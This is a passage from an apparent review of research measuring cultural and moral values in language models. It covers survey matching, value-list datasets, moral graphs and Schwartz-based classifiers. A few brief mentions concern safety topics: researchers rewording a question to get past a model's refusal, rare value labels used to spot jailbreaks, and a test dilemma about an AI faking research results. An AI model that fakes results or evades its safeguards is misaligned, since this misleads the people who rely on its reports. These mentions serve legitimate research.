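Depending only on the decoding, Mistral can be much farther from Americans than Germans are from Iranians (a distance of 0.069 on this measure), or as close to them as Britons are to Czechs (0.022). The order of the models also changes, with Qwen closest to Americans in the first column, LLaMA in the third and Mistral in the other two.

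Sampling brought the averages closer to the American ones in all eight comparisons and reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence in seven. Having the models reason before answering had mixed effects. Combined with sampling, it helped three of the models but doubled EuroLLM's distance.

Asking in a country's own language was only weakly related to how well a model matched that country. EuroLLM, a model built for European languages, was closer to Iran (a distance of 0.207) than to Germany (0.393) when it reasoned in German with greedy decoding. Both distances are far larger than any between the six countries, so this result doesn't show that EuroLLM has Iranian values.

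### Do the answers hang together?

People's opinions on different issues tend to be correlated. For example, those who want religion to have a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions across the survey's respondents, then across a model's conversations. His self-correlation distance measures the difference between the two sets of correlations. Between countries, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

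Mistral, which came closest to the American averages when it reasoned first and sampled, was 1.62 away from Americans on this measure. The overall strength of its correlations was 2.80, compared with 1.66 for Americans, so one answer from a familiar bundle tended to predict the rest better in Mistral than in people. A set of answers with no correlations at all would be 1.66 away from the Americans, only slightly farther than Mistral was. Qwen, answering with numbers only, was 2.13 away, farther than a set with no correlations.

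Libovický concludes that all four models have more rigid patterns of answers than people do. His figures don't quite support this for LLaMA. When it answered in English with only numbers, its correlations were weaker than those in any of the six countries, and the distance between its pattern and China's was 0.93, within the range for pairs of countries. But its pattern was still 1.26 away from the American one, so a model can still match averages without reproducing how opinions correlate.

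He recommends having models reason before answering, sampling at least 100 conversations, and using several measures of distance. Most of the earlier studies he reviewed used between one and ten samples. His sampling advice is sound, because his estimates took about 100 conversations to stabilize. He favors reasoning first partly because it resembles how people use chatbots, which is reasonable, and partly because it gives the closest match, which is circular if the purpose is to find out how closely models match people.

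### Noise, tone and refusals

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave the ten map questions to 12 models, using 30 versions of the instructions. For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio,

(σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

The first term measures how much a model's answers vary when the researchers repeat the same prompt, the second how much they vary between versions of the prompt, and the third how much the models' average answers differ from each other. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that could be scored. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's on only two. The ratio depends on which models are in the study, since adding one with extreme answers would increase the denominator and make the others look more reliable.

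Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral by up to 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. Qwen2.5-3B was so far towards the secular end that it fell outside the part of the map that Nguyen and Ahmad drew, so its answers were reliable but did not resemble those of any country on the map.

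Two models couldn't be placed on the map because they refused some of the questions. Llama 3.1 refused those about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the one about national pride. These are among the questions that best distinguish cultures, so a safety-trained model may refuse the ones most needed to place it. Nguyen and Ahmad first reworded the question about God to get around a refusal, but this made it the least reliable of the ten. When they restored the survey's wording, the question's median ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

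All the models Nguyen and Ahmad could place were in the self-expression half of the map, including the Chinese ones. This agrees with Tao and colleagues' main finding, but is harder to explain by the origin of the training data alone. They asked every question in English, so Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't tell whether the Chinese models would have answered differently in Chinese.

A different test checks whether a model responds to the content of the questions. Many questionnaires contain statements with opposite meanings, such as "I like order" and "I leave things in a mess", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. Didenko and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires. Average agreement with the two kinds of statement was negatively correlated in people (−0.69 to −0.82) but positively correlated in the models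 (0.61 to 0.81). Models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with its opposite, so much of what looked like a profile was a tendency to agree.

### Scenarios instead of survey questions

*GYROval* presents a benchmark of the same name, which replaces the survey's questions with 224 short scenarios. In each, the model chooses between two acceptable actions at opposite ends of one of Welzel's two dimensions, sacred–secular or obedient–emancipative. A model's score is the share of its choices at the secular or emancipative end. The scenarios cover seven themes, from family to science, and four roles: advising someone, acting as an agent, choosing for someone, and judging what someone did.

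Didenko and colleagues first compared 14 instruments for measuring the values or culture of language models. They found that the main theories behind them (Schwartz's values, the Inglehart–Welzel map and the psychologist Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture) have no common scale. For example, a model's score for self-direction, one of Schwartz's values, can't be converted into a position between sacred and secular on the Inglehart–Welzel map. By their count, only three of the 14 studies reported how repeatable a model's results were. One study gave four models 45 questions from the World Values Survey and recorded a single answer to each.

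They then tested 20 models. The average share of secular or emancipative choices was 0.57 when the models acted as agents and 0.80 when they judged someone else's behaviour. The share also varied by theme, from 0.55 for science to 0.76 for family. So a score means little unless we know which situations produced it.

The order of the models was more stable than their scores. Didenko and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. Across the four roles, W was 0.74 for obedient–emancipative and 0.51 for sacred–secular, compared with an average of 0.25 for random rankings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first or second in every role, while T-lite, a Russian model, ranged from 4th to 19th on the obedient–emancipative dimension. The team also tested eleven models in Russian, and neither the language nor the sampling temperature changed their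 order much. In an earlier study by the same team, which used short attitude questions, changing the language often mattered more than changing the model.

A flaw in the benchmark could produce some of this stability. A word-based check could tell which option was secular or emancipative in 141 scenarios. That option came second in 129 of them, and the main test never reversed the order. A model that tends to choose the second option would therefore score high in every role, theme and language. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and plan to repeat the test with the options reversed. A pilot study found no large effect of order, but they have no record of its size or of the models it used.

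They also haven't given the scenarios to people, so we don't know whether Swedes and Egyptians, who are far apart on the map, would choose differently.

### What a match shows

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four recent models on 40 countries. They asked each model what percentage of a population would choose each option, rather than which option the model itself would choose, and averaged ten repetitions. When they named the country, the models' average error was between 0.15 and 0.24 on a map where the typical country is 0.40 from the centre. Without a country name, it was between 0.49 and 0.62. The models placed Iran most accurately and Thailand least accurately. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries with the largest errors.

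These results show that the models contain a good deal of information about national opinion. A model could describe opinions without sharing them, as a pollster can, so the results don't establish that it holds those opinions. The models may also have learned the survey's published results during training, in which case a match between their answers and the survey partly measures memory.

The models are worse at reproducing change over time. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, they reproduced between 45 and 68 per cent of the movement. In the six countries that had reversed direction, the four models reproduced the reversal in 4 of 24 model-country pairs. Naming the year of the latest survey made practically no difference to accuracy.

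Daryani and colleagues also report that the models' pictures of countries are 4.5 to 7 years out of date. They calculated this by finding the survey wave closest to each model's answer. That wave can't be later than the latest one, so every error counts as a delay. Picking a wave at random would give an average delay of at least one wave, and Claude Opus 4.8's average was 0.97 waves. On average, all four models' answers are closest to the latest wave, so they aren't random, but the delay in years is probably exaggerated.

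For value learning, a match is useful evidence that a model could supply a rough prior about a population, but weaker evidence about any one member. Training a model towards survey answers is riskier. Libovický reports that Adilazuarda and colleagues found in 2025 that such training can make cultures look more alike and damage the model's factual knowledge. The average answer may also be uncommon. In the example about work, a model that always answered 3 would match the national average exactly but agree with only a fifth of the people.

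## Value lists made by AI researchers from situations, conversations and interviews

Everyone who takes the World Values Survey or the questionnaires of Schwartz and Haidt answers the same questions. Someone nursing a dying parent or closing a business may have concerns that those questions don't mention. AI researchers have therefore compiled lists from more specific material: descriptions of situations, conversations with chatbots, interviews about particular choices, and the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. Language models do much of the work of reading this material and naming the values in it, so a list can contain thousands of values instead of Schwartz's ten. However, a list that is supposed to describe people can then also reflect the model's tendencies.

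### Asking a model what matters in a situation

Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Value Kaleidoscope*, had GPT-4 list the values, rights and duties that bear on each of 31,000 situations. The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 entries. Values are goods or ideals that people pursue, such as happiness. Rights are claims that people have against others, and duties are obligations to others.

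The situations came from people who had typed them into the public demo of Delphi, a model that judges whether an act is good or bad. From 1.3 million of these, the researchers removed questions and anything that wasn't an action or had nothing to do with morality, and cut back the sexual and offensive ones. GPT-4 then wrote a batch of values, rights and duties for each situation, explained the connection, and marked whether each one supports the act, opposes it or could do either. The whole dataset cost $1,043.80 to generate. This is the entry for driving 50 mph over the speed limit to get one's wife to a hospital:

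| Kind | Consideration | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Safety | Opposes |
| Value | Well-being | Supports |
| Value | Respect for the law | Opposes |
| Right | Access to healthcare | Supports |
| Right | Safety | Opposes |
| Duty | Protect one's family | Supports |
| Duty | Obey the law | Opposes |
| Duty | Drive responsibly | Opposes |

ValuePrism contains about 4,200 different values, 4,600 rights and 12,800 duties, many of them near-synonyms, because nobody sorted the entries into a smaller set of categories. In the table, safety is listed as both a value and a right, and the law appears twice.

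The repetition does no harm to a reader, but it matters when a program adds the entries up. Sorensen and colleagues trained a smaller model, Kaleido, on ValuePrism. Given a new situation, it produces 100 candidate entries, drops the irrelevant and repetitive ones, and returns about eight. It can also turn them into a verdict on an act *a*:

V(*a*) = Σ R(*v*|*a*) × V(*v*|*a*).

R is how relevant the entry *v* is to the act, and V(*v*|*a*) is how far the entry supports the act (positive) or opposes it (negative). The sum is easy to inspect, and a user can give zero weight to any value they want to ignore. But the total depends on how many entries each concern gets. For "driving at the maximum speed of the road", Kaleido lists one value in support, efficiency, and six entries against, three about safety and three about obeying traffic rules. The total is −5 if every entry counts as 1, but −1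 if each concern counts once. Kaleido checks for repetition only among entries of the same kind, so it can't detect that a duty repeats a value. The three entries about rules are also doubtful, because driving at the maximum permitted speed is legal.

Two groups of people checked ValuePrism, with very different results. Three crowdworkers reviewed each entry in a tenth of it, and all three approved 91 per cent of those entries. When asked to add anything missing, they made suggestions only 0.35 per cent of the time. The second group, 613 Americans from varied backgrounds, judged entries for 100 situations. They agreed with 81 per cent of the entries and said a perspective was missing 30 per cent of the time.

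Sorensen and colleagues reply that a person can find an entry reasonable without agreeing with it, which is a fair explanation of the 81 per cent. They add that many people who reported a missing perspective wrote only "Yes", or something that didn't fit the division into values, rights and duties. The true rate of omissions probably lies between the two figures, since it is easier to say that a value is missing than to think of one. The paper's ethics statement mentions only the lower figure.

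Sorensen and colleagues found no significant differences between demographic groups after correcting for running 32 tests. Two tests had been significant before the correction, about as many as chance would produce. However, the sample included only 34 Hispanic people and nine who were non-binary or chose "other", so sizeable differences could have gone unnoticed. All the participants lived in the United States, and the researchers hope to repeat the study elsewhere.

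A more serious problem is that Kaleido learned relevance from GPT-4. It was trained to treat the entries GPT-4 had written for a situation as relevant, and entries from other situations as irrelevant. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this trains it to predict GPT-4's output rather than people's judgments. To test how much this matters, they had 18 people judge the relevance of each of 700 entries. Kaleido's scores had a correlation of between 0.25 and 0.31, depending on model size, with the share of people who found an entry relevant. Even at 0.31, the scores account for less than a tenth of the variation in that share.

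People preferred Kaleido's lists to GPT-4's in 55.5 per cent of comparisons, but they also liked longer lists. A version of Kaleido that gave 11 entries won 58 per cent of the time, and one that gave five won 39 per cent. GPT-4's lists averaged seven entries and standard Kaleido's averaged 8.2, so length may explain part of Kaleido's advantage.

The situations in ValuePrism are also unrepresentative of ordinary life. The largest cluster has 732 cases of stealing bread to relieve hunger. Other clusters are about killing or saving mosquitoes, killing a bear, and the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about sacrificing one person to save several. People who enter such situations into a moral-judgment system are often testing it. ValuePrism can still supply labels for a wide range of situations (it contains 40 of the 41 rights that the researchers found in the Universal Declaration of Human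 Rights), but how often a value appears in it is weak evidence of how often that value matters to people.

### The values in Claude's replies

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used conversations that people were having for their own purposes. Its main list is of values expressed by Claude, the AI assistant made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic, not of human values. These values are the considerations that seem to influence Claude's replies. For example, if a user complains that their job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

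The researchers started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. A small Claude model removed those that called mainly for facts, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each transcript and named the values in one to four words. No human read the conversations, and the researchers discarded labels that occurred in only one or a few of them to protect privacy. That left 3,307 values. A clustering program grouped labels with similar meanings, a Claude model named the groups, and the researchers edited the names. Repeating this produced 266 groups, then 26, then five.

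| Top-level group | Share of all mentions | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Efficiency, quality, use of resources |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Rigour, logical consistency, learning |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community, respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, boundaries, preventing harm |
| Personal | 11.1% | Authenticity, autonomy, personal growth |

The researchers had told the program to produce five top-level groups, so the number isn't a finding. The values were grouped by what their labels mean, whereas Schwartz's circle is based on correlations between people's ratings. A cluster of similar labels therefore doesn't show that Claude's replies tend to express those values together.

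Huang and colleagues illustrated the extraction by running it on public conversations with ChatGPT. In one, a user wants proof that currency trading violates Islamic law, and the assistant describes both sides of the debate and recommends asking a scholar. The labels were "epistemic humility", "religious respect", "neutrality" and "deference to expertise". In another, the user wants a shorter name for an artificial dessert on a shopping website, and the labels included "helpfulness" and "efficiency". The "helpfulness" label was based on the assistant doing what the user asked, and a stricter prompt that looked only for values the assistant had stated found none in that conversation.

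Helpfulness is the most common value on Claude's list, at 23.4 per cent of conversations, followed by professionalism at 22.9 and transparency at 17.4. The instructions for extracting values begin with the question of where the AI helps users achieve what they value, which makes that result more likely. Huang and colleagues considered leaving out such service values but decided that the picture would then be incomplete. Keeping them is reasonable in a description of Claude's behaviour, but it makes the top of the list uninformative.

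The rarer labels are more informative. "Healthy boundaries" is typical of relationship advice, "historical accuracy" of questions about controversial events, and "harm prevention" of refusals. Three-quarters of the values each occur in less than 0.04 per cent of conversations, or fewer than about 125. Some of the rarest, such as "dominance" and "amorality", helped the researchers find possible jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around Claude's safety training.

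A label can also describe the text that a user asked for. If Claude writes a prayer for someone, the extraction might record "religious devotion", and Huang and colleagues accept that this doesn't show that Claude holds that value. The list of 2,483 human values that they extracted from users' messages has the same problem. "Authenticity" came first, but it occurred most often when the task was writing marketing material, fiction, or job applications and other career documents. Wanting an advertisement to sound authentic is weak evidence of what someone cares about in life. Over half of the conversations contained no explicit human value.

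Six reviewers checked the extraction on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted the labels for Claude's values in 79 of them (98.8 per cent). The reviewers were supposed to think of their own labels before judging whether the model's covered them, but they could see the model's answers, and the researchers didn't test whether the reviewers agreed with one another. The result shows that the labels are plausible, but another careful reader might have produced quite different ones.

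Another objection is that a Claude model labelled the values in Claude's own replies. Huang and colleagues concede that it may be predisposed to find helpfulness, because its training emphasised it, but reply that it may also be better at recognising the principles behind those replies. Both effects would come from the same training, and a check on 80 conversations can't separate them. Huang and colleagues also report that the values fit the "helpful, honest, harmless" framework that guided Claude's training. That could mean that the training worked, or that the labelling model tends to find the values it was trained on. Labelling the same conversations with another company's model would help to decide between these explanations.

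Even if this list were perfectly accurate, it would be a poor source of human values, because it would record values that Anthropic had already trained into the model.

### Correlations between models, and panels of models

*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the lexical method, which collects value words from dictionaries, by using text written by language models instead. One language model extracts perceptions from the text, and another names the values behind them. After a filtering step, a third scores how strongly various models hold each value, and the researchers derive the structure from correlations between the scores. "Clarity" and "efficiency" would be grouped together only if models that score high on one also tend to score high on the other. Using correlations in this way is closer to Schwartz's procedure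 than Anthropic's clustering is. But language models write the text, name the values and do the scoring, so a value that models generally overlook could be missing at every stage.

*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) combines the older inventories with the newer lists. Its system places texts in hierarchies for Schwartz's values, the moral foundations, rights and duties. At each level, seven language models vote on the category. A category wins if it gets at least five votes or leads by at least two, so three votes can be enough if the other four each go to a different category. People decide the cases that the models can't settle. One text, about stealing bread to save a starving child, is labelled "compassion".

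The researchers also wanted a list in everyday language, so they had Kaleido propose entries, reviewed them by hand, and kept 142 values, 107 rights and 158 duties. This list is far more manageable than ValuePrism's thousands of entries, but it still derives, through Kaleido, from answers GPT-4 gave in 2023. Reviewers can easily reject a bad entry, but they are less likely to notice that one is missing because GPT-4 never wrote it.

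Kim and colleagues also show how unreliable a single model's judgment can be. They asked several models to score texts from −10 to 10 on each of Schwartz's values. The models disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed a value 48 per cent of the time. When the models instead ranked texts against each other, and a statistical model turned the rankings into scores, this fell to 29 per cent. Agreement with human labels on which of two texts expresses a value more strongly rose from 77.4 to 84.2 per cent. But 29 per cent is still a lot of disagreement, which is a reason to be cautious about ValuePrism, where GPT-4 alone decided what each entry supports or opposes.

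### General values and values that belong to a context

Anthropic's hierarchy contains "patient autonomy", "learner autonomy" and "team autonomy". Schwartz would probably count all three as self-direction, because he defines values as goals that hold across situations. Other researchers think an AI system needs to know the differences between them. Respecting a patient's autonomy involves informed consent, while respecting a learner's may involve letting them make a mistake.

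When people talk about a particular use of AI, they mention both values specific to that setting and more general ones. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), participants who discussed AI in research named scientific integrity, reliability and replicability. They also named sustainability, care and respect, which they wanted to uphold everywhere. All the groups mentioned common scientific values, but they added different ones.

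Enrico Liscio and colleagues designed *Axies* (2021) to identify context-specific values. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) describes Liscio's approach as data-driven and text-based. The list of values is drawn from what people have written about a subject, such as a local energy project, instead of being fixed in advance. Liscio later treated identifying values as the first part of a larger task called value inference. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) explains that researchers have to identify the values relevant to a decision and then estimate how a person ranks them. It recommends using both the person's choices and the reasons they give, since the two together are more informative than either alone.

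A context-specific list gives clearer guidance but is harder to reuse. A list made for an energy project won't help much in a hospital, and researchers can't compare a person's priorities in the two places if the lists share no values. *ValueCompass* (2024) keeps a general list, Schwartz's 56 specific values, and measures those values in 28 combinations of country and topic. This can show that someone wants equality in one setting and not in another, but it can't identify values missing from the list, such as informed consent.

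### Interviews and the moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, think that words such as "justice" are too vague to guide a model in any context. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as the criteria people use in choosing, except those that are merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend needs it to be open and wants to be able to talk intimately there. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it concerns something the person cherishes.

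Their method records each value on a card, with a title, a short summary and a list of things the person pays attention to when choosing. The paper shows three cards that could all be called honesty. Someone with the "Epistemic Humility" card looks for doubts about a claim and separates facts from speculation. Someone with the "Honest Exchange" card looks for precise wording and for chances to let the other person contribute. Someone with the "Embodied Authenticity" card notices whether what they are saying feels true to them. Rokeach's survey would give all three people the same item, "honest". The cards deal well with the problem Homant found, that students who valued freedom meant different things by it.

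A chatbot conducts the interviews. It starts with a request someone might make to an AI model, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion, and asks the participant what the model should consider. It then asks about choices the participant has made and what they paid attention to, until it can write a card. One criterion was whether the reply encourages the girl to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and another was whether it helps her find people with more life experience. The paper associates the first with the political left and the second with the right, but a model could easily satisfy both.

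Participants then compare cards. They consider one value wiser than another in a context if, once they had learned to choose by it, they would no longer need the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other or balance it with a further concern. Each judgment links two cards in a context, and together the links form a moral graph. In each context, a model would use the cards judged wisest.

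Klingefjord and colleagues prefer this to voting on values or averaging them. They argue that people often disagree because they live in different circumstances, and that an average discards what some of them have learned. But the graph still involves voting. If 60 people think card A is wiser than card B and 40 think the reverse, some rule has to determine the direction of the link. The paper describes a value as being "voted" the wisest. The difference from an ordinary vote is that participants are asked what someone could learn, not merely what they prefer.

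The trial used a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. Of the participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value didn't rank highest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had chosen experts beforehand. The representative sample is an advantage over ValuePrism and Anthropic's list, which depend on whoever happened to use a demo or a chatbot.

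These results support one of the six criteria that Klingefjord and colleagues set for a training target, that the people affected should regard it as legitimate. The other five are that it should be fine-grained, generalisable, scalable, robust and auditable. Participants' satisfaction doesn't show that a model trained on the graph would behave well, and the researchers left the training for future work.

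The method also depends heavily on Taylor's theory. If a participant says that abortion is murder, the chatbot asks about the participant's own choices until it has something more personal, rather than recording the statement as a value. Klingefjord and colleagues defend this by saying that such statements are ideological, because they aim to justify a political arrangement, and that people often repeat slogans about issues they haven't thought much about. They also think their cards are harder to fake, because people know what to pay attention to only if they have lived by a value.

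That is a good defence against slogans, but some people have thought about abortion for years and still believe that it wrongs the unborn child. Their belief is about what others are owed, and a card about how to advise a frightened girl may leave it out. Some of the agreement at the end may therefore come from leaving out what the participants disagreed about. This may help a chatbot give advice that most people can accept, but it would misrepresent the public's views to anyone deciding on a law.

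The chatbot also writes the cards, and the participants approve them. Participants reported having a better idea afterwards of what was important to them. Either the interview helped them express values they already had, or it gave them well-phrased ones that they were happy to adopt. A second interview with a different chatbot would be a useful test, because values that people already held should produce similar cards.

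### Values from developers' own documents

Researchers can also draw value lists from the documents AI companies publish on how their models should behave. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, reduced the principles in Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec to 16 classes of value, including truthfulness, care, privacy, justice and creativity. They call the resulting test LitmusValues. Schwartz's theory and Haidt's work also influenced the grouping.

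To find out how models rank the 16 classes, the researchers needed situations in which the values conflict. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn each of 1,040 yes-or-no questions about AI risks into ten dilemmas, then drew 3,000 of these at random. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers that another AI has been faking the results of its medical research, but exposing the fraud would stop trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Claude also named the values behind each of the two possible actions and assigned them to classes. If a model chooses to expose the fraud, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. The researchers converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used for chess players, and ranked the classes from 1 to 16.

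Two people rated how far each value in 150 of the dilemmas supported its action. The average rating was 4.25 out of 5, with substantial agreement between the raters (a weighted kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect). As with ValuePrism, this check can detect a wrong label more easily than a missing one. It also doesn't test whether the 16 classes are the right ones or the right number.

Chiu and colleagues argue that the companies' principles are reliable guides to the values AI models should have, because extensive user feedback has shaped them. This feedback is some evidence of what the public wants, but it comes from customers, and companies also have to consider the law, their reputation and their costs. People affected by a model who don't use it may not be heard at all. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, which wrote one of the documents and made the model that did the labelling.

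Taking the list from company documents shapes the findings. All the leading models tested in 2025 ranked privacy first or second. Chiu and colleagues see this as a sign that developers share the goal of protecting data, and suggest that privacy laws may be one reason. Such a list is well suited to checking whether models follow the documents. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked care among their top three values, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked it 10th and 11th. But the list provides little evidence that people in general would put privacy first.

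Chiu and colleagues acknowledge that the classes may lean towards Western ideas of value. They used only English so that differences in language ability wouldn't affect the results. Didenko and colleagues criticise this collection of dilemmas and three similar ones for being limited to English and for reporting little about reliability.

The rankings also depend on who is affected. When Chiu and colleagues calculated separate rankings for humans and for other AI systems, justice was on average 6.9 places higher for humans and privacy 5.9 places higher, while communication was 6.3 places lower. These are large shifts in a ranking with only 16 places. A single ranking averages over these differences, so a developer who wants to know how a model will treat a patient's records should test it on dilemmas about patients.

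## Schwartz's values used to measure, steer and train language models

Many AI researchers who need a list of values use Schwartz's ten instead of compiling their own. The list is short and comes with questionnaires, and Schwartz's circular arrangement of the values predicts which ones should rise and fall together. Researchers have used the list to measure the values in models' answers, to label text, and to change how models respond. So far they have found it much easier to change a model's questionnaire answers than its judgments or choices.

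### Do models' answers form the circle?

The simplest way to measure a model's values is to have it fill in a questionnaire. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) had three open models rate several hundred statements about Schwartz's ten values, and most of the values received fairly high ratings. Raw scores like these show little about priorities, so centring matters for models as well as for people.

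Researchers can also test whether the ten values are related to each other in a model's answers as they are in people's. This requires correlations across many different respondents, so Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, used prompts to turn each of seven models into a simulated population. Despite the title, they did no training. Each prompt told the model to imagine being a person who greatly values, for example, power, and briefly described what power means in Schwartz's theory. The model filled in a 40-item PVQ 100 times for each prompt. In 2025, Naama Rozen and other colleagues had already used prompts based on Schwartz's theory to make the correlations between a model's values more like people's.

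The values formed a circle in all seven models. Yehudai and colleagues fitted each model's map of the values to the human map and scored the match, with 1 as a perfect fit. The scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.84 when every value had the same number of simulated people. The average rose from 0.79 to 0.83 when they matched the mixture to real populations, in which up to 53 per cent of people have no dominant value. They simulated the people with no dominant value by running the model without a value prompt.

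To produce the circle, the models must have raised the value each prompt named and also adjusted the other values roughly as people do. If each prompt had raised only the value it named, every pair of values would have had the same correlation, −1/9, and the map would have had no order. The models may have learned these adjustments from descriptions of people, or of Schwartz's theory, in their training data. The result shows that a model can play characters with coherent values, which is different from having such values itself.

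### Comparing 106 models with people

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, argue that models have values of their own. They sent 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, using 625 scenarios, and converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. They also converted the answers of about 95,000 people in the latest World Values Survey into scores on the same values.

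On Zhang and colleagues' measure, the two countries farthest apart were 0.484 from each other, and most models were farther than that from their closest country. About 92 per cent of the squared distance came from differences in average scores. Of 21 representative models, 11 also varied less in their answers than the population of any country. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training has concentrated models' values in a narrow region at the edge of the human range. The people most similar to the models belong to a type that scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction and makes up about a tenth of respondents.

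The finding that a model's answers vary less than a country's is weaker than it sounds, because it compares repeated answers from one system with answers from different people. One person's answers to the same questions, repeated thousands of times, would probably also vary less than a country's.

The distances also depend on the conversion. The World Values Survey isn't a Schwartz questionnaire, and the converted scores rank power second among people worldwide, although it comes last in Schwartz's own data. Libovický compared answers to the survey's questions directly and found that one small model could be as close to Americans as Britons are to Czechs. The claim that models fall outside the human range may therefore not hold for other methods.

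*Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) gives better evidence that models' answers have a narrow range. It used stories instead of survey questions. Wu and Piper translated plot summaries of 14 novels into 14 languages and had three people write the moral of each version. Seven models did the same task, with instructions to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country. People liked the morals from GPT-4o and Gemini, which were close in meaning to the human ones. But the models' morals varied less across languages than the human ones and, when sorted by Schwartz's values, covered a narrower set.

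Wu and Piper replaced about 12 per cent of the human morals because they looked too much like AI output. This could exaggerate the difference, though they report that the results hold when the discarded morals are included. People's morals were barely more alike within a language than across languages (0.011 higher on a similarity measure that averaged 0.42 across languages). So the models' morals probably lacked the variety found between individual readers more than that found between cultures.

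### How accurately can models label Schwartz's values?

To measure values in free text, researchers need a classifier, and the usual summary of a classifier's accuracy is F1. Precision (*P*) is the share of its labels that are correct, recall (*R*) is the share of true cases it finds, and

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, tested a classifier that decides whether a sentence supports a given value, opposes it or does neither. Its F1 was 0.66. Accuracy ranged from 0.51 for security to 0.82 for conformity, but the conformity figure overstates how well the classifier does. F1 for conformity was only 0.57 when all three answers counted equally, which suggests that one answer is much more common than the others and that the classifier does well mainly on that one.

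*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) examines the errors 20 language models made when choosing the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 per value. For example, the correct label is self-direction for a text whose writer insists that people have to study and gain knowledge on their own. The models' first choice was right 68 per cent of the time, and the right value was among their top three 89 per cent of the time. In about half of the errors, the model chose a value next to the correct one on Schwartz's circle, twice as many as would be expected from each model's general preference for certain labels.

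| Value in the text | Wrong label | How often | Reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

Schwartz expects neighbouring values to mix, so some confusion between them is harmless. Errors that go mainly in one direction matter more, because they don't cancel out when a researcher counts labels. For example, a demand for everyone to have equal access to a hospital, which expresses universalism, can be labelled as kindness to patients. Universalism was the main value in 10 per cent of the texts but received only 5.8 per cent of the labels, so anyone relying on these models would underestimate how common it is by about two-fifths.

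The errors also differ between models. One model labelled 80 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence. Another usually labelled hedonism as stimulation, and a third usually made the reverse error. A developer who switches labelling models could therefore mistake a change in labelling for a change in values.

Ordinary text is probably harder to label than these 1,000 examples. To select them, Chetvergov and colleagues had two models label 43,165 texts, with one model also able to answer that a text expressed no value. They kept the 34 per cent on which both models chose the same value, then took the highest-scoring texts for each value. Two human annotators still chose the same value for only 62 per cent of the selected texts.

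The best model, Gemma-4-26B, matched the reference labels 86 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the human annotators. The reference labels came from language models, so another language model may match them partly because it has similar tendencies. The higher score therefore doesn't establish that Gemma understands values better than people do.

### Turning ratings and text into ten numbers

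To steer a model towards a set of values, researchers first have to express both the model's current values and the target values as numbers. With ten values, each set is a vector of ten numbers. Each number can be the average rating for that value on a questionnaire. Researchers can also use a classifier to score each text reply 1, 0 or −1 for each value, then average the scores over many replies.

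For VALUEFLOW, Kim and colleagues used rankings instead, because models disagree less about rankings than about direct ratings. In their statistical model, every text has a strength θ, and the probability that a judge ranks text A above text B is

P(A above B) = e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B).

If judges rank text A above text B 73 per cent of the time, their strengths differ by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The researchers estimated strengths for 10,000 texts per value and rescaled them to run from −10 to 10. A judge model scores a new reply by ranking it among five of these texts, then among two other sets of five.

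Each value has its own scale, so a 4 on benevolence doesn't mean the same as a 4 on power. The scores can therefore show that a reply became more benevolent, but not that it prioritizes benevolence over power.

Once there is a target vector *t*, researchers can measure how far a model's vector *x* is from it:

*d*² = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ)².

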